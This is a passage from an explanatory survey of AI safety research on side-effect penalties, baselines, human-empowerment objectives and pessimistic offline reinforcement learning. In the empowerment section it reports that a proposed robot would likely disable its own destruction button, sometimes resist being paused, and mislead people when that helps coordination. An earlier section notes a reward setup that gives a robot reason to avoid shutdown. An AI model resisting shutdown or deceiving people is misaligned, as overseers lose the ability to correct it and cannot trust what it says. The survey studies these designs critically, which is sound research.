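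*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar estimate to make a robot ask for help when its current state looks irreversible. This seems a better use of an unreliable signal, since a false alarm takes a little of someone's time instead of ruling out the action.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (*Learning to Undo*, 2025) criticise the 2021 method because it depends on past behaviour, uses a short time window, applies a single threshold to all situations and has no way to undo a mistake. For each action in each state, their program keeps a running estimate of how often the agent got back to that state within a set number of steps. The agent's penalty grows as this estimate falls. If a step goes much worse than expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state.

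In a grid world with a cliff, this method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average reward by 55%. In a simulated taxi task, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9%. Sorstkins and colleagues removed the method's components in turn and found that most of the benefit came from returning the agent to its previous state. A simulator can always do this, and a program that edits files can sometimes restore a saved copy, but a robot cannot restore a broken vase.

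The new estimate also measures how often the agent did go back, not whether it could. If an agent insulates a loft and the family keeps the insulation, the estimate falls towards zero, just as it does for a smashed vase.

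## Which other baselines have been proposed, and what does each give up?

Suppose somebody switches on a robot in the morning, when the hall is dry and its wall is white. Later, a resident sends the robot to fetch a parcel from the front door. On the way, it passes a pipe that has started to leak and another resident who is painting the wall green. If the robot walks on, water will soak the hall and the wall will end up green. The residents all want it to fix the leak and leave the painter alone.

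In this example, each of these changes counts as a deviation of 0.2, and the penalty weight λ is 10. The robot loses 0.5 of reward for the time it spends fixing the pipe, and the same amount for taking the painter's brush away. The table shows how much reward the robot loses under each plan, with the penalty counted once.

| Baseline | Walk on | Fix the pipe | Take the brush | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
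| Starting state | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Inaction | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot fixes the pipe and takes the brush, while with the other two it walks on without doing either. All three baselines treat the leak and the painting alike, because fixing the pipe changes the robot's score by the same amount as taking the brush. Changing λ doesn't help. With the starting-state baseline, the robot intervenes in both cases when λ is above 2.5 and in neither when it is below.

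A deviation measure could rate the leak as the larger change, say 0.5. With the starting-state baseline, the robot would then fix the pipe and leave the painter alone at any λ between 1 and 2.5. But these numbers measure only the size of a change, not whether anyone wants it. If the painter were painting the whole stairwell and the leak were only a drip, the robot might take the painter's brush and ignore the drip.

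In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong wrote that an agent needs to know that a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon taking flight is fine. Vika replied that measures of lost options already penalise the death more heavily, but later agreed that impact measures probably need some such knowledge. Vika suggested that an agent might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

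### Keeping a finished repair

Suppose a resident asks for the repair, and the robot earns a one-time reward of 5 for it. The inaction baseline penalizes the robot by 2 at every later step because the hall is dry, so the robot has a reason to break the pipe again. Vika's preferred remedy keeps this baseline but, as with the rescued vase, rewards the agent for every step on which the task stays done. If a dry hall earns 3 per step, the robot gains a net 1 per step by leaving the pipe mended. Vika thinks it is fair to expect designers to describe what an agent should achieve.

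With 100 steps to go, that adds up to 100 units of reward that the robot would lose if an engineer switched it off. Lindner and colleagues raised this shutdown problem. It arises in the usual set-up because the reward stops when shutdown ends the episode. The robot would lose nothing if the designers counted a dry hall equally after shutdown. Lindner and colleagues also object that many tasks have no finished state to reward. For example, a robot that delivers parcels all day earns something for each one, and no single condition of the house means the task is finished.

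Where such a reward isn't feasible, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the repair, the robot compares the world with one where it did nothing from that moment on. The pipe is mended in that world too, so breaking it would be a new deviation. Before it earns the reward, the robot still has a reason to clean up after itself, such as by mopping up mud it tracked onto the stairs. Afterwards, the mud is part of the baseline, so that reason is gone. Vika therefore adds a forecast at each restart to penalise harm that is still to come.

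This works only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for progress, such as a fraction of a point for every metre the robot moves closer to the parcel. The baseline would then restart at every metre, so it would effectively be the stepwise baseline again, and the robot would have no reason to mop the stairs.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise that depends on time instead of reward. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. A robot that plans ten minutes ahead has a reason to close the front door behind it, but no reason to flood a marsh it drained ten years ago. It could still gain by breaking the pipe within ten minutes of mending it. The penalty also excludes any harm that occurs after those ten minutes.

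Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to separate the task's purpose from its by-products. The agent may not interfere with anything the completed task causes, but it may reverse the other effects of its actions. The robot leaves the hall dry because an arrow runs from the mended pipe to the dry hall. It can clear the tools off the stairs and close the cellar door, since the mended pipe caused neither problem.

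The method requires someone to supply the graph and covers only tasks with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open its extension to other tasks. The method would presumably also preserve bad consequences of the task. If the restored water pressure burst an old joint upstairs, the new flood would be an effect of the repair, so the robot would have to leave it alone.

### A better default than doing nothing

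All of these proposals stop the robot from undoing a repair, at least for a while, but none gives it a reason to fix a leak that nobody mentioned. Designers could provide one by changing what counts as normal. In the discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested replacing the no-op with a trained "dumber" policy, so that the agent compares each action with what would ordinarily happen.

Suppose the default policy is that of a caretaker who tightens leaking joints and lets residents paint. Fixing the pipe now has a deviation of 0 and walking past it has a deviation of 0.2, so the robot fixes it at any λ above 2.5. Taking the brush still incurs a penalty. The robot treats the two cases differently because the default policy already contains the information the robot was missing.

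Lindner and colleagues note that designing a safe default policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and isn't always feasible. The default policy's limitations also become part of the baseline. If the caretaker only ever put a bucket under the leak, the robot would be penalized for fixing the pipe.

Medicine has a similar problem. Li and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the treatment that works better on average leaves that patient worse off than the alternative would have. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Suppose surgery cures 60% of patients and medication cures 50%. Even a perfect trial would establish only those two rates, and the share of patients whom medication would cure but surgery would not could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

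*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) raises this objection and adds that ranking treatments by this kind of harm can produce a cycle. Here is a made-up case with three equally common types of patient, where higher scores are better.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Treatment A is worse than B for only a third of patients, B is worse than C for only a third, and C is worse than A for only a third. Each treatment therefore looks safe or dangerous depending on which of the other two is the baseline. The paper's alternative definition of harm relies on effects across the whole population, which a trial can measure.

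Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, which Lindner and colleagues also recommend, relies on averages too. In the hall, it would filter out noise such as small changes in the painter's brushstrokes, but it can't show which of the remaining changes people would welcome. Taking the brush might lower the chance of a green wall by evening from 70% to 0%. Fixing the pipe might raise the chance of a dry hall from 5% to 100%, a bigger shift, so the repair would incur a bigger penalty.

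### Asking which changes people mind

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups: those it has permission to change, those it is forbidden to change, and those it has no instructions about. It treats the third group as forbidden until a person says otherwise. This amounts to a strict starting-state baseline with a list of exceptions, which the robot extends by asking questions.

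Asking about every object in a house would be too burdensome, so the program first works out which answers could affect its plan. It plans as if it could change anything and records which unknown features the plan would change. It then forbids various combinations of those features and plans again, until no new features turn up. In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route dirties a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the next best routes involve moving one of two boxes and opening a door. A third box and another door don't appear in any of these plans, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

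If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question that would leave it with the least regret under the worst possible answers. Regret here is how far the result falls short of what a different question could have achieved. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 1,500 random arrangements of ten carpets. Wherever they compared it with an exhaustive search, it matched the search's results in much less time. Its advantage over a greedier method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered.

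That version assumes the robot already has one permitted route and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that starts with none. In one of its examples, put in household terms, the robot can take two routes. Both cross a carpet, and then the robot must move a box on one route or open a door on the other. It thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is allowed to dirty the carpet, and a 0.6 probability each that it is allowed to move the box or open the door. If it asks first about the box or the door, which are more likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks first about the carpet, which both routes cross, it needs 1.7. When the answers rule out every route, the robot reports that it can't do the job safely.

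In the examples, only the robot changes the features in question, but the formal rule bans every state in which a forbidden feature differs from its starting value, even if the robot didn't change it. In the hall, the quickest trip for the parcel lets the floor get wet and the wall turn green, so both features would be relevant. If the robot could ask about both, and the residents replied that the wall may change but the floor must stay dry, it would fix the pipe and leave the painter alone. If it could ask only one question, it might ask about the floor and then take the painter's brush because it had no answer about the wall.

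The method doesn't help with improvements outside the task. The robot would never ask Alice about her wobbly table, because no route to the parcel involves fixing it. The method also assumes that the robot and the person divide the world into the same features.

Some newer work focuses on what people forgot to convey while teaching a robot. In a user study with a real robot arm, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had the robot name the feature it was unsure about, such as a laptop on the table, before requesting more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) argue that asking for another demonstration burdens someone who has already struggled to convey that feature. Their robot instead asks people to state preferences, choosing questions about the features that earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions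 by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In their user study, the targeted questions and the accompanying explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted.

### Giving the agent a reason to help

A robot can also get a positive reason to help without waiting for answers. The agent that rescued people from vats in Tong and colleagues' experiments does this by adding a term to the stepwise penalty. Leaving out a scaling factor, its reward is:

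R = R_env − α · R_nse + β · R_emp

R_env is the specified reward, and R_nse is the average loss in the agent's own ability to pursue a set of random goals, compared with the no-op. To compute R_emp, the agent estimates how much its action would improve or worsen its own prospects if it were in the other person's position. The weights α and β set how much each term matters.

The penalty was essential only where there was nobody to rescue. It was less useful in the most complicated layout, where one blow could smash several vats at once. With both terms, the agent freed the person in 99.7% of episodes and left 52% of the vats intact. Without the penalty, it freed the person every time and left 56% intact.

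The extra term also assumes that whatever hinders the agent hinders people, and vice versa. A robot with waterproof wheels crosses a puddle as easily as a dry floor. When it simulates itself in the painter's place, the flood makes no difference, so it has no reason to fix the leak.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the robot increase what people are able to achieve, without guessing what any particular person wants. They tested this in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from a goal square. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

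Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, refine the measure. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C_g, the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

I = log₂ Σ C_g²

The paper suggests squaring the probabilities by default, which favours reliable options. Two certain outcomes give 1 bit, while four outcomes that each have a 50% chance give 0 bits.

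This measure does surprisingly well in the hall example. The painter can leave the wall white or make it green, each with certainty, and so has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power over it. If the robot takes the brush, the wall can only stay white and the painter's power falls to 0. If the residents have a 50% chance of repairing the leak themselves, a wet hall is certain and a dry one has a probability of 0.5, which gives them log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. If the robot mends the pipe, the hall is dry and the residents can still wet it with a bucket, so their power rises to 1 bit. The robot therefore repairs the pipe and leaves the painter alone, without having been told that dry floors are good.

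But the result depends on the list of possible goals and on the robot's model of how people behave. If the list contained only wall colours, the robot wouldn't take the leak into account.

Power also has to be shared out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* offers a warning here: the 2025 paper shows that an assistant can increase its user's power while reducing a bystander's influence. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power with a formula that gives the most weight to people who have the least:

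P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing their last bit. With three people, gains for two can outweigh the third's loss. If the painter drops from 1 bit to 0 while two neighbours rise from 1 bit to 3, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so P rises. The robot could then take the brush for the neighbours' benefit. A higher ξ would prevent this trade.

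The robot would also check some orders before carrying them out, since people make mistakes and some actions can't be undone. In one of the paper's models, a person gives the wrong order or confirmation 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot does best by asking for one confirmation. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they meant from about 0.89 to 0.96, and a second confirmation would lower it slightly.

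Heitzig and Potham expect that in most cases the robot would disable a button that would destroy it, because its help is part of people's power. It would usually let people pause it, unless it estimated that its help was too valuable to interrupt. They also expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them coordinate. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

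They mention a more conservative use, in which the robot pursues another aim but must not let human power fall below its starting level. This would apply the starting-state baseline to power instead of to the world. It would let the painter paint, but it might be impossible to satisfy. If a resident broke a leg, perhaps nothing the robot did could restore human power to its original level.

### What each proposal needs to know

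The table compares the proposals in the hall scene. Its last column lists what designers have to provide beyond an ordinary penalty. The answers in the last two rows are inferences from the formulas, since nobody has run these agents in such a scene.

| Proposal | Fixes the leak unasked? | Stops the painter? | Undoes a repair it earned a reward for? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, with reward while the task stays done | No | No | No, if the reward exceeds the penalty | A description of the finished task |
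| Inaction baseline, restarted at each reward | No | No | No | Rare rewards |
| Inaction baseline, with a causal graph | No | No | No | The graph and a definite goal |
| Inaction baseline, comparing probabilities | No | No | Yes | Forecasts of many possible outcomes |
| Stepwise comparison with a caretaker's policy | Yes, if the caretaker would | No | No | A competent default policy |
| Asking about features | Yes, if told to keep the floor dry | Not if told the wall may change | No | Answers from the residents |
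| Stepwise baseline, with a model of others' interests | Only if a wet floor hinders the robot | Probably not | Probably not | Experience that resembles people's |
| Human power | Yes, if a wet hall limits people | Usually not | No | Possible goals and a model of human behaviour |

Whenever the robot fixes the leak but leaves the painter alone, it has some information about people, from a caretaker's habits, the residents' answers, its own experience or a list of human goals. With the inaction baselines, the robot leaves the painter alone without such information, but only because it leaves every outside process alone, including the leak.

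If designers had complete knowledge of what people want, they could follow Marklund and colleagues, who treat the world without the agent as a threshold of value. The agent's performance is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without the agent, and beneficial if it leaves them better off. Departing from the baseline is not penalized in itself.

Suppose the dry hall is worth 5 to the residents and the green wall is worth 3. Without the robot, they would get only the wall, worth 3. A robot that fixes the pipe and leaves the painter alone brings the total to 8. One that fixes the pipe but also takes the painter's brush brings it to 5, which is still above the threshold. Marklund and colleagues propose the measure to analyse how badly a misaligned agent could perform, and for that purpose it is right not to count the second robot as a catastrophe. But as a rule for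 everyday conduct, the measure would let a robot override the painter as long as it did enough good elsewhere.

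## When does pessimism about untested actions keep an agent to past practice?

The baselines discussed so far were states of the world or courses of events, but when an agent learns from records of past behaviour, those records become the baseline. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying out any actions. Each record lists a state, the action someone took there, the reward, and the state that followed. The policy that produced the records, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors, is called the behaviour policy.

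Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real-life problems take this form, because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or expensive. One of their examples is a model that recommends treatments in intensive care.

Many offline methods are pessimistic. An action with few records has a wide range of plausible values, and a pessimistic agent judges the action by the low end of that range, whether the action is good or bad. How closely this ties the agent to past practice depends on how varied that practice was.

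### Lucky results in small samples

An agent without pessimism estimates each action's average reward from the dataset and picks the action with the highest estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an example with 1,000 actions where this fails badly. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 attempts at it. The other 999 each succeed 1% of the time, and the dataset contains one attempt at each. The chance that at least one of these bad actions succeeded on its only attempt is more than 99.99%. Such an action has an estimated success rate of 100%, so the agent prefers it to the good one, and more data about the good one would not help.

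The errors in the individual estimates average out to zero, but, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, the agent picks the highest estimate. That estimate is often high because of luck, which has the most effect where records are few. Buckman and colleagues add that a single large overestimate can mislead the agent, whereas underestimates do little damage as long as one good action keeps a fair estimate. This is the main argument for pessimism.

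### A clinic with two treatments

Suppose a clinic has given its standard treatment to 10,000 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and a new treatment to 25 patients, of whom 80% recovered. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin of error for each rate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of patients and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate lies outside the margin. At δ = 0.05, the usual 95% level, the estimates are:

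| Treatment | Patients | Recovery rate | Margin | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.586 |
| New | 25 | 0.80 | 0.272 | 0.528 |

An agent that maximises the low estimate gives everyone the standard treatment. If the new treatment had kept its 80% recovery rate over 41 patients, its low estimate would have been 0.588 and the agent would have chosen it. But the dataset is fixed, so the agent never gets results from the 16 additional patients it would need.

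This refusal may be either entrenchment or sensible caution. If the new treatment were no better than the standard one, 20 or more recoveries out of 25 would happen about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that it is better. But if the clinic had tried 50 such treatments and this was the best of them, at least one would do that well by chance about 77% of the time, so the agent would be right to distrust the result.

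Even with the same records and confidence level, the agent's choice also depends on how its designers calculate the margin. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, so its margins are rather wide when the only outcomes are recovery and failure. Exact 95% intervals for such data put the low estimates at about 0.590 for the standard treatment and 0.593 for the new one, so an agent using them would choose the new treatment instead of the standard one.

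Suppose the clinic follows the agent's advice and later retrains it on the enlarged records, which now cover 100,000 patients on the standard treatment and still only 25 on the new one. The standard treatment's low estimate has risen to 0.596, so the new treatment would need 45 patients instead of 41. That number never exceeds 47, but the new treatment gains no patients as long as the clinic keeps following the agent's advice.

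A small trial would settle the matter with little harm to patients. If the new treatment cures only 50% of patients, giving it to 16 more people would mean 1.6 fewer recoveries on average. If it cures 80%, switching would bring 200 extra recoveries for every 1,000 later patients. The pessimistic agent never makes this comparison, because it only counts uncertainty against an action. Agents that are free to experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, which encourages them to try unfamiliar actions. Jin and colleagues note that their pessimistic penalty is this bonus with its sign reversed.

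### Two ways to lower an estimate

Most problems involve several decisions in a row, so an agent also has to estimate what each action leads to. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts with the last decision and works backwards. For each state and action, it computes:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

Γ is the margin of error, which is large where there are few records. The algorithm keeps the result between zero and the most reward that could still be earned. It then picks the action with the highest Q and uses that Q as the value of the state when it moves back a step.

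Because the algorithm works backwards from later steps, it can mark down even a common action. Suppose the clinic has referred 5,000 patients to a specialist, but only 25 of them have records of what the specialist did next, and 80% of those 25 recovered. The agent has plenty of data on referrals, but values a referral at no more than 0.528 because it has so little data on what follows. It therefore keeps patients on the standard treatment instead of referring them.

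*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method that lowers the estimates during training, so that each new policy is chosen against a lower bound on its value. As *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes it, the method adds this term to the ordinary training error:

α · (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of recorded actions)

The program can draw the sampled actions at random. Training minimizes the whole sum, so it pushes down the values of the sampled actions and pushes up those of the recorded ones. For a common action, the two pushes largely cancel out or even leave its value higher, but a rare action gets almost no upward push. The number α sets the strength of the effect.

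In a simple version of the clinic, the program samples the two treatments equally often, and the ordinary error is half the squared difference between the estimate and the observed result. Each estimate changes by −α · (m/p − 1), where m is the treatment's share of the samples and p is its share of the records. The new treatment has one of the 401 records, so its estimate falls by 199.5α, while the standard treatment's estimate rises by about 0.5α. The standard treatment has the higher estimate whenever α is above 0.001.

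Now suppose the clinic has a hundred times as many patients on each treatment, with the same recovery rates.

| Patients on standard and new treatment | Low estimates from Hoeffding's inequality | Conservative Q-learning at α = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 25 | 0.586 and 0.528 | 0.601 and 0.401 |
| 1,000,000 and 2,500 | 0.599 and 0.773 | 0.601 and 0.401 |

With 2,500 patients, there is little doubt that the new treatment is better, and the agent that uses margins of error switches to it. Conservative Q-learning at a fixed α still rejects it, because its penalty depends on how rare the treatment is in the records rather than on how much the clinic knows about it.

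Buckman and colleagues prove that this difference holds more generally. They distinguish pessimism based on uncertainty, which fades as the data grow, from pessimism based on closeness to the data, which can keep an agent from the best policy even with infinite data. They put conservative Q-learning in the second group. In their grid world, with up to 200,000 recorded steps, only the uncertainty-based method of the two approached the best possible performance.

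Closeness-based methods were still the practical choice for neural networks, because in 2020 Buckman and colleagues knew of no useful way to calculate a network's uncertainty. They tested one such method on four simplified Atari games. It copied good play when the records came from a good player, and usually improved somewhat on the recorded play when the records were more varied. In Freeway, however, it did barely better than copying, even on records from which the method without pessimism learned to play almost perfectly.

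### What the records have to contain

A pessimistic agent can still act differently from the people in the records. Suppose the clinic had given two treatments to 5,000 patients each, with recovery rates of 60% and 70%. The low estimates are 0.581 and 0.681, so the agent gives everyone the better treatment, even if no doctor ever did so, and the overall recovery rate rises from 65% to 70%.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's shortfall from the best policy is at most:

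2 × the sum of Γ over all steps, averaged over what the best policy would do

This bound includes only the best policy's actions, so very sparse records of other actions don't weaken it. If the new treatment is the best, the bound for the clinic is 2 × 0.272 = 0.54, which is a weak guarantee. If the records also had 10,000 patients on the new treatment, the bound would be 0.03.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a guarantee that holds for any comparison policy, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance which policy is best. The agent does nearly as well as the comparison policy, or better, provided the records cover that policy. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by dividing how often the policy would take an action in a given situation by how often the records show that action in that situation. This ratio is about 1 for always using the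 standard treatment and 401 for always using the new one. The possible shortfall grows with the square root of the ratio, which is about 20 for the new treatment and matches its margin of error, 20 times that of the standard treatment. Without pessimism, the guarantee would depend on the worst-covered policy the agent could have chosen.

An agent can also combine the habits of different people. One doctor might choose the better first treatment and the worse follow-up, while a colleague does the reverse. If their patients pass through the same states in between, the records cover each half of a policy that neither doctor used. Jiang and Xie point out that older methods, which reweight whole case histories, cannot do this because no complete history shows the combination. But combining the halves is safe only if the state includes everything that matters. Otherwise, the first treatment could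 have a hidden effect that makes the better follow-up dangerous, and the agent could not detect this from the records.

An agent trained on the records of a clinic whose doctors disagreed therefore has more room to improve than one trained on the records of a clinic that enforced a strict protocol. Yin and colleagues list the assumptions about coverage that researchers have used, from the strongest, that the records include every action in every reachable state, to the weakest, that they include whatever one best policy would do. Hospital records can't be expected to meet the first, and they fail even the second if the best policy would use an untried treatment.

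Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the records contain nothing about what a better policy would do. Such assumptions can be reasonable. Jin and colleagues analyse a version of their algorithm in which actions share measurable features, so what the agent learns about one carries over to others. If the new treatment were a higher dose of the standard one, records of several other doses might be enough to judge it. Shared features help least with treatments unlike any the clinic has used. Where the records cover a new policy poorly, Steier advises holding it back until more data are available. That protects patients from a bad policy, but only if somebody collects the data.

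### Regret, and comparison with past practice

A careful designer could minimise regret, which is how far the result falls short of the better treatment, instead of maximising the low estimate. The two rules choose differently in an abstract example from Jiang and Xie, and also in the clinic, where Hoeffding's margins put the standard treatment between 0.586 and 0.614 and the new one between 0.528 and 1.

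| Who gets the new treatment | Lowest plausible recovery rate | Largest plausible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| Everyone | 0.528 | 0.085 |
| 83% of patients | 0.538 | 0.071 |

If the clinic stays with the standard treatment, it might miss a cure that works for everyone, whereas switching would lose it at most a few percentage points. An agent that minimises regret would therefore choose the new treatment over the standard one, and would do slightly better still by mixing them.

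This rule counts a missed improvement as a loss, which pessimism does not, but it can be reckless. For a treatment nobody has tried, the plausible range is 0 to 1, and the same calculation would give the treatment to about 40% of patients. Few people would want a clinic to do that, so the rule also needs a limit on untested actions.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare each new policy with the behaviour policy, the past practice that produced the data. One program proposes a policy, and another looks for value estimates that fit the data and make the policy look as bad as possible relative to past practice. The first program then tries to maximise this worst-case advantage. Past practice has zero advantage over itself under any estimates, so the agent can always get a worst-case advantage of zero by repeating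 it. Cheng and colleagues prove that, if the programs can represent the behaviour policy and the true values, the chosen policy is never worse than the behaviour policy, however the designers balance pessimism against agreement with the data.

They consider this important in medicine, where they say it is ethical to introduce a new way of treating patients only when one is confident that it is no worse than the old one. Absolute pessimism, which maximises the low estimate itself, provides this assurance only at well-chosen settings.

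In a simplified version of the clinic, the agent keeps past practice exactly as it was, giving the new treatment to one patient in 401. Giving it to more people might hurt them, and giving it to fewer might deprive them of a cure. To justify a full switch, the new treatment's low estimate would have to exceed the standard one's high estimate. That takes 54 patients at the same recovery rate, compared with 41 for an agent that maximises the low estimate. But the more demanding agent also keeps producing evidence. If the clinic added later patients to its records, that agent could switch after roughly 10,000 more of them, whereas the one that maximises the low estimate would never see another patient on the new treatment.

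In this method, past practice sets a minimum for performance, and the agent can do much better where the records support it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, the agent outperformed the behaviour policy as they varied the main setting from 0.01 to 10. When that setting is zero, the method ignores rewards and resembles plain copying.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses estimates that are lower than the data justify. Its method reduces this excessive pessimism by learning from several consecutive recorded steps at once instead of one at a time. Kim and Oh prove that the agent does at least as well as the behaviour policy and can come close to the best one. The method also consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline test problems. It is stable partly because it brings its estimates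 closer to the value of the behaviour policy, which keeps them tied to past practice. Better estimates make fuller use of the data from the 25 patients, but they can't replace data from the missing 16.

### When the records matter more than the reward

Designers can get an agent with an impact penalty to make a change by putting enough reward on that change. Even that may not work with a sufficiently pessimistic offline agent. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. These rewards were all zero, random, or reversed in sign so that good results counted as bad.

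Many of the agents learned the task anyway. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling over. Agents trained on wrong rewards often hopped better than the behaviour policy, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, though the wrong rewards did not encourage that.

Li and colleagues explain this by how pessimism works over many steps. An agent that expects the worst outside the data tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as it runs. Mathematically, it behaves as if it were maximising the reward it was given under a constraint never to leave those situations. The hopping records stopped whenever the robot fell, so the agent had to stay upright to remain within them for long. In a small grid world with a key and some lava, recordings ended early when the agent touched the lava.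 A pessimistic agent reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that copied the records failed.

The effect disappeared when the records did not favour good behaviour. In a running task where every recording had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than past behaviour. They also did worse on records from many different policies, because an agent could stay within those records in many ways, some of them bad. Variety in the records therefore gives an agent with a good reward more to choose from, but removes a protection from an agent with a bad one.

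For a designer who doesn't trust the written reward, this is an advantage. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the records of a set of safety tests, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on what remained. The algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised safety methods, except in one group of tasks. Designers can thus improve the baseline by removing bad practice from the records, but this doesn't add good practice that nobody recorded.

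The same mechanism can block a change that the designers have asked for. Suppose a hospital's records include only patients who stayed at least three nights after an operation. Its managers now reward the agent for early discharge because they have good evidence that it is safe. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would still keep everyone for three nights, since it has no records of what happens to people who go home sooner. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, the agent will not behave as intended even if its reward is correct.

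### An agent with a mentor

The offline agent has no one who will try untested actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns while it acts and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models, one by one, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst result among those models is highest.

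Suppose the agent works in a clinic, with a doctor as its mentor, and is considering a drug that nobody there has used.

| World-model | Probability | Value of standard treatment | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works well | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The drug does little | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The drug is fatal | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over all three models would value the drug at 0.82 and prescribe it. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models, values the drug at 0.2 and stays with the standard treatment. At β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and prescribes the drug.

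To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model at random according to its beliefs, along with a model of how the doctor behaves. It works out how much reward the doctor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive number, the agent defers to the doctor. Suppose the agent has drawn the first world-model and a doctor who would prescribe the drug. The doctor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6. If the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

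Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For a given type of event, the probability that the agent avoids being the first to cause it, for as long as it runs, is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world-model, and c is the ratio to w of the probability it assigns to a doomsday copy, which matches the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If c and w are both 0.01, then β = 0.999999 guarantees at least a 99% chance of avoiding the event. At β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

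The proof depends on the doomsday copy. Until the event happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation before then can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers.

The argument applies to any event, good or bad, that a program of limited complexity could recognise, such as the first release of a poison or the first cure of a disease. The theorem therefore protects people from failures the designers never thought of, but it also rules out improvements nobody has made before, unless the mentor makes them first. Once the doctor has prescribed the drug and rewards have continued, the evidence refutes the doomsday copy for that drug.

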